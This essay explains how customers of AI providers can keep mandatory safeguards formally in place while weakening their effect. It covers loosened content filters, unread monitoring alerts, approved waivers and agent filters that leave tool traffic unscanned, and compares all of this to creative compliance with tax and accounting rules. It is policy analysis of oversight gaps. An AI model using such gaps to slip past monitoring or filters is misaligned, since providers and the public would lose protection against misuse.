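# How customers weaken the safeguards that AI providers make mandatory, and which safeguards hold

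## Who supplies AI safeguards and who can change them

AI safeguards are measures that prevent or detect harmful use of an artificial intelligence model, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large models and sell access to them with safeguards attached. These include filters that block certain requests, monitoring for misuse, identity checks and rules of use. The companies sell much of this access to other businesses, which build their own products on the models. These businesses connect to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

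A provider is a company that trains a model or sells access to it, including a cloud company that resells it. A customer is a business that builds on the model, and laws often call it the deployer. An end user is a person who uses the customer's product. Providers call some safeguards mandatory, meaning that a customer may not decline them for a given model or use. Even a mandatory safeguard can have settings, logs or alerts that only the customer handles, and its effect then depends on what the customer does with them.

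The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the published policies of six AI companies in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024). The companies filtered abusive content in their own apps and gave people a way to report it. All six also offered safety tools for products that other businesses built on the same models, but those businesses were mostly free to leave the tools off. Only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its monitoring. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both added compulsory checks for their more capable models.

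### One request, four parties

In a hypothetical case, a company that sells software to hospitals has built an assistant on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The company buys access through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells models from several developers. A pharmacist at one of the hospitals asks the assistant how a certain toxin damages the liver.

The pharmacist sees her question and the answer, but not the standing instructions that the software company has placed before her question, and she cannot tell who keeps a copy of what she asked. If the answer is dangerous, she can complain to the software company, but it may well not pass the complaint on to the AI provider. A customer whose product breaks the provider's rules has little reason to tell the provider. The Center for American Progress gave the example of My AI, the chatbot that Snapchat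 built on an OpenAI model. Users could report a bad answer to Snapchat, but OpenAI did not require Snapchat to pass the report on.

The software company has the most control at the moment of use. It writes the instructions, decides which files and databases the model can reach, and can add its own filters before and after the model. It can also choose to read every request and answer. AWS lets customers log these in full, but the customer has to turn logging on, and neither AWS nor the model's developer can read the logs. Some customers add another middleman, a gateway that routes requests to several providers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, one such gateway can pass the provider a code for each end user, so that the provider can act against one person and leave the rest of the product running.

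AWS runs the model from a copy of the developer's software, in accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so Anthropic sees neither the pharmacist's question nor the reply. For Fable models, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to these models. Customers can turn retention off, but AWS then refuses their requests to these models, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS can also suspend customers who break the rules or ignore its questions about how they use the service.

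Anthropic did most of its part before the pharmacist typed anything, when it trained the model, built the checks that come with it and wrote the usage policy. How much traffic it can see afterwards depends on how the business buys access to the model. When a business buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic runs the model and holds the stored traffic. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, Microsoft supplies the cloud but Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, so flagged content can still go to Anthropic's trust and safety staff, as InfoQ (2026) reported. For other developers' models that Microsoft hosts itself, Microsoft processes the prompts and does not share them with the developer. Either Amazon or Anthropic could therefore see the pharmacist's question, depending on a purchasing decision she knows nothing about, and nobody monitors the traffic on all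 the routes.

The legal paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a problem of knowledge as much as of access. It notes that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them, while the business using a model knows its own use thoroughly but may never learn of the failure modes. Some risks belong to neither party because they arise only when the parts interact. The paper also identifies another party, the recipient, who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it. Here the recipient is the patient.

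### Six kinds of safeguard

Trained-in refusals are part of the model. The provider trains it to decline certain requests, such as help with malicious code or fraud, as Anthropic describes in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

Real-time classifiers are separate models that check each request or answer as it happens and can block it. On Fable models, they check every request for offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI. They also check whatever the model reads, including files and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. They may block toxicology questions, so the pharmacist's requests could be affected.

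Adjustable content filters screen for broader categories, such as hate or violence. Microsoft runs such filters and lets customers set how strict they are. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, and its *Safety best practices* suggests that customers may prefer to build their own filter.

Cross-session monitoring analyzes stored traffic across many requests and accounts. Some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, or spread an espionage campaign over weeks of harmless-looking tasks. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives this as its reason for storing prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic calls models "covered" if they are capable enough to be subject to such extra mandatory policies.

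Identity or eligibility checks determine who gets access or who gets fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some blocks for security professionals. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Other conditions rest on the organisation's own word, such as the requirement for the higher tiers that it carry out background checks.

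Terms of use are a contract that forbids certain uses and allows the provider to cut off a customer that breaks it. The customer also has to make sure its own users follow the provider's rules, as the professional association ISACA advises businesses that build on other companies' models.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What the customer decides or does |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | In the model | Writes the instructions around each question; may retrain the model on its own examples where the provider allows it |
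| Real-time classifiers | On the provider's machines, at each request | Chooses what its product does after a block |
| Adjustable content filters | On the provider's machines or the customer's | Sets the strictness; often decides whether to filter at all |
| Cross-session monitoring | On the provider's machines, over stored traffic | Turns storage on where it was off; identifies end users; acts on warnings |
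| Identity or eligibility checks | With the provider, before access | Attests to its own practices; assigns access to its staff |
| Terms of use | In the contract | Passes the rules on to end users and enforces them |

In the table, "the provider's machines" can mean the reseller's machines. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes Google's own detector for child sexual abuse images from the filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models". A developer's checks can therefore run on computers that the developer doesn't own and can't inspect. Updates may also take longer to reach those computers. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, its own services got the new version first, and the other clouds were to get it later.

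The first two rows need the least from the customer, but they still leave the customer something to do. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model normally takes over and the user sees a notice. Through the API, this happens only if the customer has set it up. The block holds in either case, but without that setup the customer's program receives a formally successful reply with a code indicating that the model stopped, and the software company's engineers decide whether the pharmacist gets an explanation, a weaker answer or a blank screen.

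### Shared responsibility

The industry calls this division of labour shared responsibility, a term from cloud computing, where the cloud company secures the data centre and the customer secures whatever it runs there. Microsoft applies the idea to three layers: the AI platform, the application and its use. It generally holds whoever performs a task responsible for it, and adds that a provider may offer its security controls to the customer as settings.

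The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, offers a fuller version in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which rests on the principle that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model's developer is accountable for how susceptible the model is to the trick and for documenting that weakness. The cloud company is accountable for keeping tenants apart so that the damage does not spread. The application's builder is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation that deployed it is accountable for having classified the data and for having an incident plan. CoSAI observes that without such a scheme, the developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames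 the tenant and the application team blames the limits of the model.

The scheme is less tidy for content filtering, where CoSAI makes the model's developer "accountable" and the organisation that uses the system "responsible". In ordinary management usage, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. So the developer answers for a filter that somebody else operates, perhaps on a cloud the developer cannot see into. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that accountability is coherent only when the same party has both the knowledge and the control. Under CoSAI's allocation, the developer can easily be accountable for content filtering without having both.

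### Why providers leave so much to customers, and why they impose some safeguards anyway

Providers let customers change some safeguards partly because customers know how their product is used. A question about lethal doses is routine from a hospital pharmacist but alarming in a homework app for children. A rule that ignores this difference can block legitimate questions. Anthropic calls its Fable safeguards intentionally broad, and it does not recommend these models for professional biology research because the safeguards stop so many legitimate questions.

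Confidentiality is another reason customers resist safeguards. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold data that they are not allowed to show to outsiders, and every safeguard that stores or reviews traffic exposes it to someone. InfoQ quotes a consultant who wrote on Reddit that a big Dutch bank refuses to use Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry because of how they handle data. That is a single anonymous report, but the cloud companies clearly expect such clients. AWS, for example, gives organisations a ready-made policy that stops their staff from turning on data retention. Providers also have a financial reason to accommodate these clients. The Center for American Progress expected AI companies to earn the most from products that other businesses build, and a provider that insisted on reviewing all traffic would presumably lose some of those businesses to one that did not.

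However, some harms fall on the public rather than on any customer. If someone uses a hospital assistant to work on a pathogen, the victims are not parties to any of the contracts, and the software company may never learn what happened. Anthropic justifies its classifiers by the danger of large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons, and a customer cannot accept those risks on the public's behalf. Each customer also sees only its own traffic, so if an attacker spreads the work over many accounts at many companies, only the provider or the reseller is in a position to notice the pattern.

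### What Anthropic leaves optional

Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a list for its API customers, most clearly shows the distinction between compulsory and optional safeguards. It presents four tiers as "strategies to consider".

At the basic tier, the customer stores an identifier with each request so that it can find violations later, and considers giving each end user an identifier and requiring an account. The customer decides whether to send Anthropic scrambled versions of the user identifiers. It also explains the permitted uses and warns, slows down or suspends repeat offenders. At the intermediate tier, the customer limits end users to a fixed set of prompts or documents, or switches on extra safety filters that Anthropic supplies free. Bedrock customers can also store prompts and answers for their own evaluation. At the advanced tier, the customer runs a moderation check on every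 end user's prompt before it reaches Claude. The comprehensive tier adds an internal team that reviews flagged prompts and removes users with high violation rates.

A customer must comply with Anthropic's terms and usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend or end its access if it fails to do so. Adopting none of the four tiers of measures does not in itself break a rule. Yet these measures would identify the person behind a harmful request. The last and most demanding tier contains the human review that most people would picture on hearing that a company monitors its AI for misuse.

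OpenAI draws a similar line between what it requires and what it leaves to customers, but a customer's choice affects how much access it can lose. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. Identifiers for individual end users are "recommended but not required", but sending them lets OpenAI block the offending user instead of the whole organisation. This gives customers a reason to send identifiers, at least if they expect to get caught. OpenAI acknowledges that the block works only if the customer stops the same person from opening a new account.

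How far such arrangements can be trusted depends on the customer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models at the point of use, from monitoring to enforcement. Fifteen already have commercial versions in production. But they hold up only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to middling skill, and none of the twenty was rated adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the mechanisms. They fit the division of labour described above, in which many safeguards require the customer to do part of the work.

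Most customers have a product to ship. They intend to follow the rules and will do what they require, but they have no particular enthusiasm for safety. What protection does a mandatory safeguard still provide when such a customer controls part of it?

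## What "mandatory" means when the customer holds the settings

The answer depends first on what the provider lets the customer change. A customer can switch off some safeguards on a settings page, while others stay on whatever the customer does or signs. The arrangements in use form a scale of five steps:

1. On by default but removable. The safeguard runs unless the customer turns it off, and any customer may do so without asking.
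2. Adjustable above a floor. Any customer may weaken the safeguard, but only down to a minimum that the provider sets.
3. Waivable on approval. The provider may release a customer from the safeguard if the customer applies and the provider agrees.
4. A condition of access. The customer may refuse the safeguard but then cannot use the model that comes with it.
5. Fixed for everyone. No setting, contract or approval removes the safeguard.

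Only a fixed safeguard is mandatory without exception. Nothing on the first step is mandatory, and on the second step only the minimum level is. A waivable safeguard is mandatory until the provider agrees to waive it, and a condition of access applies only to customers who want that particular model.

The scale ranks safeguards by how hard they are to remove, not by how well they work. A fixed filter that misses most harmful content protects fewer people than a removable one that catches it and is left on by most customers. But for a customer who wants to do as little as possible, the default matters less than the minimum configuration, meaning the weakest settings and the least effort that still count as having the safeguard.

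### Filters that any customer can weaken

Microsoft screens prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks medium and high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can tighten the filter to block low-severity content too, or loosen it to block only high. Turning it off needs Microsoft's approval, so customers without approval must at least block high-severity content.

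That floor is much lower than the default. Under Microsoft's severity definitions, instructions for committing a violent act against someone are medium severity, as is advice on how to injure oneself. High severity covers material such as terrorist propaganda, attack planning and suicide methods. On the loosest setting, a customer therefore still has violence and self-harm filters, but they let through some instructions that the default would block. The model may still refuse to write them, because its trained refusals don't depend on the filters.

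Microsoft has other filters that are on by default but that any customer can turn off. One looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules. Others look for copyrighted text and for code copied from public sources. In certain scenarios, customers have to keep some of these filters on to stay covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims. A further filter, for malicious instructions hidden in documents, is off unless the customer turns it on.

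Google's adjustable filters don't cover it either. They apply to harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google's *Safety settings* justifies this by the models' "inherent safety" and says that their normal behaviour suits most uses. A customer who turns a filter on chooses one of three thresholds. In the Gemini API, these are based on how likely the content is to be harmful, not on how severe the harm would be, so a filter can block an obvious but mild insult and still let through a grave threat in ambiguous words.

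On Google Cloud, the default method also considers severity, but the permissions are oddly arranged. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a setting that stops all blocking but still sends the customer the classifier's scores, so that the customer can apply its own rules. Google restricts that setting to some customers. Customers need no permission to turn the filter off completely, which is the default and leaves them without scores.

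### Safeguards that need the provider's consent

Microsoft considers requests to turn off its filters or abuse monitoring only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Other customers can adjust the filters, but not below Microsoft's minimum. In December 2025, Microsoft's documentation added that nobody could become a managed customer at that time.

Google makes a similar distinction based on the customer's contract. It logs some prompts to detect abuse, but exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement by default. Customers on the standard terms have to apply for an exemption.

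Some checks can continue after a provider grants a waiver. When Microsoft waives abuse monitoring, it stops storing prompts for human review, but automated systems may still examine prompts and answers as they pass through. If those systems find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. OpenAI also requires approval before it excludes a customer's content from its monitoring logs. It makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance, and it can withdraw the arrangement for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks.

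Stability AI, which sells image generators, asks for more evidence in advance. According to its *Custom Safeguards / Request to Disable Default Safeguards*, a customer that wants the default safeguards off must describe how it prevents illegal or inappropriate images. It must also supply evidence that its methods work, such as case studies, demonstrations or certifications, and sign an agreement that it is responsible for moderation. Stability AI's staff then judge whether the customer's moderation is good enough.

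In effect, the customer replaces Stability AI's safeguard with its own, and Stability AI inspects the replacement only once. The published process includes no expiry date, later inspection or duty to report changes. If the customer halves its moderation team a year later, Stability AI may not find out.

### Conditions of access and fixed safeguards

Customers can use Anthropic's covered models only if Anthropic stores their prompts for 30 days, although its *API and data retention* allows exceptions that Anthropic expressly authorises. Anthropic can also partly waive its blocks on hacking requests through the Cyber Verification Program.

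Few safeguards are fixed for everyone. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They apply to every prompt and answer, and customers can't change them.

Detection of child sexual abuse material is the clearest case, because several providers treat it the same way. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit. If its classifier flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider otherwise discards prompts and answers after processing them. AWS checks images entering and leaving the models on Bedrock, and may block the request, review the image and report it. Google's services give customers no setting for the filter that detects this material.

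The law explains part of this. A footnote in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) attributes the exception to the legal duty to report such images. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company that gains actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. According to the Code's amendment notes, Congress in 2024 raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Companies must also preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days.

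Yet the same law doesn't require companies to monitor their users or search for this material. A provider could stop scanning without violating it, and would then rarely learn of anything it had to report. So the scanning is the providers' own policy, and the law governs what happens after they find something. Customers can't negotiate away the legal duty because it falls on the provider.

| Step | Examples in late 2026 | Minimum configuration |
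|---|---|---|
| Below the scale: off by default | Google's adjustable filters; Microsoft's filter for instructions hidden in documents | Do nothing |
| On by default but removable | Microsoft's jailbreak and copyright filters | Turn the filter off |
| Adjustable above a floor | Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Block only high-severity content |
| Waivable on approval | Microsoft's and OpenAI's abuse monitoring; Stability AI's default safeguards | Obtain approval and accept responsibility |
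| A condition of access | Anthropic's 30-day storage for covered models | Accept storage, or use another model |
| Fixed for everyone | Google's built-in protections; detection of child abuse images at OpenAI, AWS and Google | The full safeguard |

### What counts as hollowing out

Hollowing out means keeping a safeguard formally in place while its protective effect falls, without breaking the provider's rules. A customer has hollowed out a safeguard if four conditions hold:

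1. The safeguard still counts as present, and the customer has broken none of the provider's rules.
2. The safeguard protects people less than it would if the customer used it as supplied and did the work that it calls for.
3. The loss comes from something the customer did or failed to do, and the customer knows about it or would know if it took ordinary care.
4. The customer's legitimate work does not require the loss, and no other measure makes up for it.

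If the four conditions hold, the customer has hollowed out the safeguard, whatever the reason. For example, one customer may loosen a filter to get fewer complaints about blocked answers, and another because nobody had time to test the stricter setting.

An outright breach fails the first condition. Google lets customers loosen its filters, but their apps must still comply with its Prohibited Use Policy, so a customer whose app produces forbidden content has broken a rule whatever the filter setting. The provider can then act, though Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix a problem before it suspends them, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. If a customer has made a safeguard ineffective without breaking a rule, the provider may have to change its rules before it can act.

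An approved waiver also fails the first condition, because the safeguard is openly absent. The provider knows it is gone and could have refused the waiver. The customer can still weaken whatever it promised instead. For example, a Stability AI customer might keep its moderation system running after approval but stop updating it, and it would still nominally have moderation.

An honest mistake fails the third condition, and the documentation makes some mistakes easy. Microsoft's "low" threshold is the strictest filter because it blocks everything of low severity and above, while "high" blocks only the worst content. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails reverses this, labelling "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive. A cautious engineer who relies on those labels and picks "high" gets the weakest filter available without approval. Google's page on content filters lists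 the default as off, but a code sample further down lists it as blocking medium and above, so a customer who reads only the sample would believe that a filter is running.

Microsoft's overview also covers agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools such as search or email. If the customer gives an agent its own filters, they completely replace the underlying model's filters. Anything the new filters don't cover goes unscanned, including what the agent sends to its tools. An engineer who adds filters to make an agent safer could therefore end up with less protection than before. This mistake becomes hollowing out if the customer discovers it and leaves the setting unchanged.

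Sensible tailoring fails the fourth condition, because the customer's work needs the looser setting or another measure makes up for it. This condition is the hardest to apply. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, a guide on a personal website, advises insurers to set Microsoft's harm filters to the lowest level of blocking, which it notes needs no approval. For the jailbreak filter, it recommends a mode that records attacks without blocking them. An insurer that handles injury claims has good reason to accept descriptions of violence. Its reason for letting jailbreak attempts through is much less obvious, and unless somebody acts on the records, the filter is still on but stops no attacks. The guide is one person's advice, not evidence of what insurers do.

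A provider usually can't tell these cases apart from the settings. Microsoft's systems would show the same threshold for the engineer who misread the label, the insurer with injury claims and the company that was tired of complaints.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a firm analyses photographs from violent crimes for prosecutors. Microsoft's definitions put pictures of autopsies and crime scenes at medium severity for violence, so the default filter blocks the firm's ordinary work. The firm can set the filter to block only high-severity images without approval, but it needs approval to analyse images of graphic injuries, which count as high severity. Loosening the filter is tailoring, because the analysts who see the results already have the photographs, so the filter was protecting hardly anyone.

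The verdict changes if the firm uses the looser setting for anything besides evidence. Microsoft lets a customer apply one filter configuration to several deployments (separate installations of a model). If the firm applies its crime-scene configuration to a public chatbot on its website, visitors lose protection for no reason connected with evidence. Loosening the hate and sexual content filters at the same time would also remove protection without such a reason. Microsoft doesn't let customers choose a filter for each request when the input is an image, so the firm has to loosen a whole deployment and should use that deployment only for evidence.

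Customer.io sells software for marketing messages and uses Google's Gemini models for features such as translation and email subject lines. Its March 2026 release note, *Add guardrails to the content AI creates*, announced that account administrators could now set filters for four categories of content, all off by default. Google's own filters for those categories are also off by default, so Customer.io passed on the setting it received and gave its administrators a way to tighten it. Google's built-in protections still apply, and the risk from an email subject line is small. This case doesn't meet the second condition, so Customer.io hasn't hollowed out a safeguard.

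The example also shows a weakness in the definition, which measures the loss against what the provider supplied. If the provider supplies a filter that is switched off, no customer can weaken it, but the person who receives the message is no better protected than if a customer had switched it off. Google leaves the choice to Customer.io, which leaves it to the administrators of its clients' accounts. If an administrator never opens the settings page, the four filters never run, even though nobody has lowered a setting or broken a rule.

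In the last case, a customer leaves every default setting alone but never reads the logs. Real-time filters work as well as before, since Microsoft's default filter blocks the same content whether or not anyone reads about it afterwards. But some monitoring relies on the customer. If a tool flags suspicious prompts for the customer's staff and nobody reviews them, the tool protects nobody. A provider that checked only the settings would miss this failure, because the customer hasn't changed any of them.

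When AWS suspects abuse, it may email questions to the address on the customer's account. If that address belongs to an employee who left two years ago, the customer could lose access to Bedrock without ever seeing the questions. By not answering, the customer has failed to do something AWS requires, so the case is no longer hollowing out.

### How many customers change the defaults

The documentation from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Stability AI explains how to change these settings or apply for exceptions but doesn't give the number of customers who do. Microsoft doesn't say how many applications for weaker filters it receives or approves, and Stability AI doesn't say how many customers run without its default safeguards. The companies could presumably work out these numbers, since the settings are on their systems and their staff decide on the waivers.

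Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether hollowing out is widespread or rare. They also can't tell whether approval is a real barrier, because the documentation can look the same whether the process turns away half of its applicants or none. Nor can they tell how much the floor matters. If nearly all of Microsoft's customers keep the default, the gap between blocking medium-severity content and blocking only high-severity content makes little practical difference. If most of them have moved to the loosest setting, the default protects very few people.

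To measure hollowing out, a provider would have to publish the settings by type of product, along with how much harmful content reached end users at each setting. A single total would mix different cases. By default, customers who never change their settings have the main filters on at Microsoft but the adjustable ones off at Google. A count of loosened violence filters would include both the crime-evidence firm and the engineer who misread the label. A count of OpenAI's monitoring waivers would include customers that applied only because OpenAI requires reduced monitoring or ZDR before it will store their data in Japan, Canada or several other regions.

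## Creative compliance: obeying the letter and defeating the purpose

AI providers publish little about how customers use their settings, but researchers have much better records of how people respond to taxes and accounting rules. Some taxpayers arrange their affairs to obey the wording of a rule but escape its intended effect. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, calls this creative compliance. She developed the idea over several decades, partly with Christopher Whelan, through interviews with lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators.

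*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four ways to respond to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly, some complain but pay, and some break the law, for example by inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash abroad. The fourth response is creative compliance, in which taxpayers have lawyers repackage an activity so that it falls outside an expensive rule or inside a favourable one.

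For example, British employers had to pay national insurance, a payroll charge, on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began to pay part of their salaries as bonuses in shares, which staff could sell immediately. The government then extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but wasn't traded on a recognised exchange.

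Creative compliance differs from tax evasion because the taxpayer discloses the transaction and argues that the law exempts it. *Whiter Than White Collar Crime* (McBarnet, 1991) draws on interviews with 105 accountants, lawyers, judges, tax officials and others. If the authorities reject the argument, the taxpayer may have to pay the tax but is unlikely to face criminal charges, because the disclosure and a lawyer's opinion suggest an attempt to obey the law. McBarnet therefore describes creative compliance as a kind of "fraud insurance". Taxpayers could shop around for a lawyer whose opinion suited them. A scheme's legality is unknown until a court rules on it, and many schemes succeed only because nobody challenges them.

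Creative compliance is narrower than hollowing out because it takes intent and effort. Someone has to study the rule for gaps, exemptions or thresholds and arrange the activity to fit them. By contrast, a customer can hollow out a safeguard just by never reading its alerts.

### Why precise rules make it easier

Regulators often write precise rules so that everyone knows what to do. McBarnet and Whelan called this approach formalism in a 1991 article, which the legal scholar Sol Picciotto quotes in *Constructing Compliance* (2004). Under formalism, officials apply clear definitions uniformly, read them literally and look at the legal form of a transaction. But people can also use a precise definition to work out exactly what they have to avoid.

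In the 1980s, British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled who sat on its board. A could avoid meeting either test by owning exactly half of B, letting its bank own the other half, and having each of them appoint half the directors. A could still control B if A's directors had two votes each and the bank's directors had one. With three directors on each side, A would win every vote by six to three, but B's debts would stay out of A's accounts. Such a company was called an "orphan subsidiary", and McBarnet found that well-known British companies routinely used devices of this kind.

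Replacing one precise rule with another often just leads people to look for ways around the new one. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, US accounting regulators tightened the rules on debts that companies keep off their balance sheets. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) quotes an international bank's 2003 analysis of the new rules. The bank looked for exemptions that its deals might fit. Its "holy grail" was an "aggressive (but not manifestly unreasonable)" way of measuring each investor's stake that would not closely match the real risks.

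### The window tax

The English window tax shows how people respond to a precise threshold. William III introduced it in 1696 as a rough tax on wealth. Collectors could count windows from outside, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had caused resentment because they had to enter people's homes. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) examines tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 houses, most of them in the market town of Ludlow.

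In those years, houses with nine windows or fewer were exempt from the window tax. The rate was 6 pence per window for houses with 10 to 14 windows, 9 pence for 15 to 19, and 12 pence for 20 or more. Each rate applied to every window in the house, so a tenth window raised the bill from nothing to 60 pence, while an eleventh added only 6 pence. The tenth window therefore cost more than 1% of the average annual income, which was a little under £20 (4,800 pence).

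| Windows | Tax just below the threshold | Tax with one more window | Cost of that window | Share of houses just below | Share with one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 60 pence | 60 pence | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| 14 to 15 | 84 pence | 135 pence | 51 pence | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 19 to 20 | 171 pence | 240 pence | 69 pence | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Houses with nine windows were more than four times as common as houses with either eight or ten. If the tax had made no difference, the three numbers should have been similar. In *The Window Tax*, an earlier version of the study, Schwab and Oates (2014) calculated that differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the three sizes were equally common. They found the same for the other two thresholds.

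Parliament then lowered the first threshold, taxing houses with eight or nine windows as well from 1761, which allowed a second test. In a sample of 170 houses from 1761 to 1765, 27.4% had seven windows and 2.9% had eight. In the earlier sample, 3.0% had seven. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so local building habits could explain part of the difference, but the peak was at seven, just below the new threshold. When Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds, according to the historian M. Dorothy George, whom Oates and Schwab quote.

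Earlier, some householders had evaded the window tax by covering their windows until the collector had gone, so in 1747 Parliament set a fine of 20 shillings for each window that anyone blocked up and then reopened without notice. The fines and better administration apparently reduced evasion a great deal. But a householder who bricked up the tenth window for good broke no rule. The government got no window tax from that house, and the family lost light and air. In Oates and Schwab's simulation, the tax led 16.4% of households to cut back to nine windows.

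People still respond to thresholds in this way. In *Mansion Tax*, Kopczuk and Munroe (2015) found that house prices in New York and New Jersey bunch at the price at which a tax on home sales jumps. They found no evidence of evasion.

### Whether broad principles work better

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as the nine-window limit, which fix the boundary in advance, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely, which require someone to judge each case. The usual remedy for creative compliance is to add standards, or principles, that override the detailed rules. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the tax authority challenge an arrangement that fits the wording of tax law but defeats its purpose.

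Britain tried several such remedies. Its accounting regulators required companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever the legal form. Company law also required accounts to give "a true and fair view", even if that meant departing from a specific rule. The new Financial Reporting Review Panel began enforcing these rules in 1991 and announced that it would use the true-and-fair requirement to challenge technically compliant accounts.

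Ten years later, McBarnet found that the panel had never used the requirement for this purpose. It had even tended to make companies follow specific rules despite strong opinion that the result was not true and fair. The panel had used the duty to report substance once, against a small company. No director had become personally liable for costs, because no case had gone to court.

The panel had reasons to be careful. A regulator that loses in court may encourage many similar schemes, and the company may seek compensation. Winning can also backfire, as a 1981 case shows. Prosecutors won against directors who had included another company in their group's accounts before fully acquiring it. The directors argued that they already controlled it in practice. The government then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions strictly. Other companies later cited the case to justify orphan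 subsidiaries, saying that the law required them to keep these companies out of their accounts.

Principles also tend to turn back into rules. In the *Ramsay* tax case of the early 1980s, a taxpayer created an artificial loss through loans, share deals and sales that cancelled each other out. The judges looked past the legal form, observing that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Later schemes took longer to complete and included a business purpose, which the participants carefully recorded in their minutes. When Parliament replaced the precise definition of a subsidiary with a broader test of whether a company actually exercised control, some companies set up joint ventures in which each partner owned exactly half. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, so the venture appeared in neither partner's accounts.

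Broad principles may still deter some schemes. McBarnet acknowledges that a company may not try a scheme if it can't predict how a regulator will apply a principle, though her interviews and case histories can't measure how often this happens. They do show that aggressive accounting continued under the new regime, and she warns that a power loses its deterrent effect if nobody uses it.

The 2008 banking crisis damaged the reputation of principles further. Officials at the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, admitted that principles don't work on people who have none. McBarnet replied that critics were confusing principles with lenient enforcement, and that a regulator can enforce a principle strictly. David Duff similarly defends general anti-avoidance rules in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*. He calls them "notoriously difficult to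 apply", especially in countries with long, detailed tax laws, but considers them arguably essential because people may stop paying tax willingly if they see others getting away with abuse.

### The cost in certainty

Businesses object that under a broad principle they can't know in advance what the law allows, because an official may decide years later that an arrangement went against the law's purpose even though the law's wording permitted it. In the 1930s, Parliament worded its laws against foreign trusts so broadly that officials had to choose whom to tax and how much. Picciotto recounts that a leading tax barrister later said this discretion amounted to a "suspension of the rule of law".

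Detailed rules can also be uncertain if there are too many of them. An Australian project cut the rules on proving work expenses from 19,000 words to 11,000, but the first evaluation was inconclusive about whether the shorter rules were easier to understand. The legal scholar John Braithwaite proposes binding general principles supported by detailed rules that serve only as examples. A taxpayer could then rely on the examples in ordinary cases, but meeting the wording of an example would not protect a scheme that defeated the principle. Duff also favours combining principles with detailed rules, because a stated purpose would help courts apply anti-avoidance rules consistently.

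### Picciotto's objection

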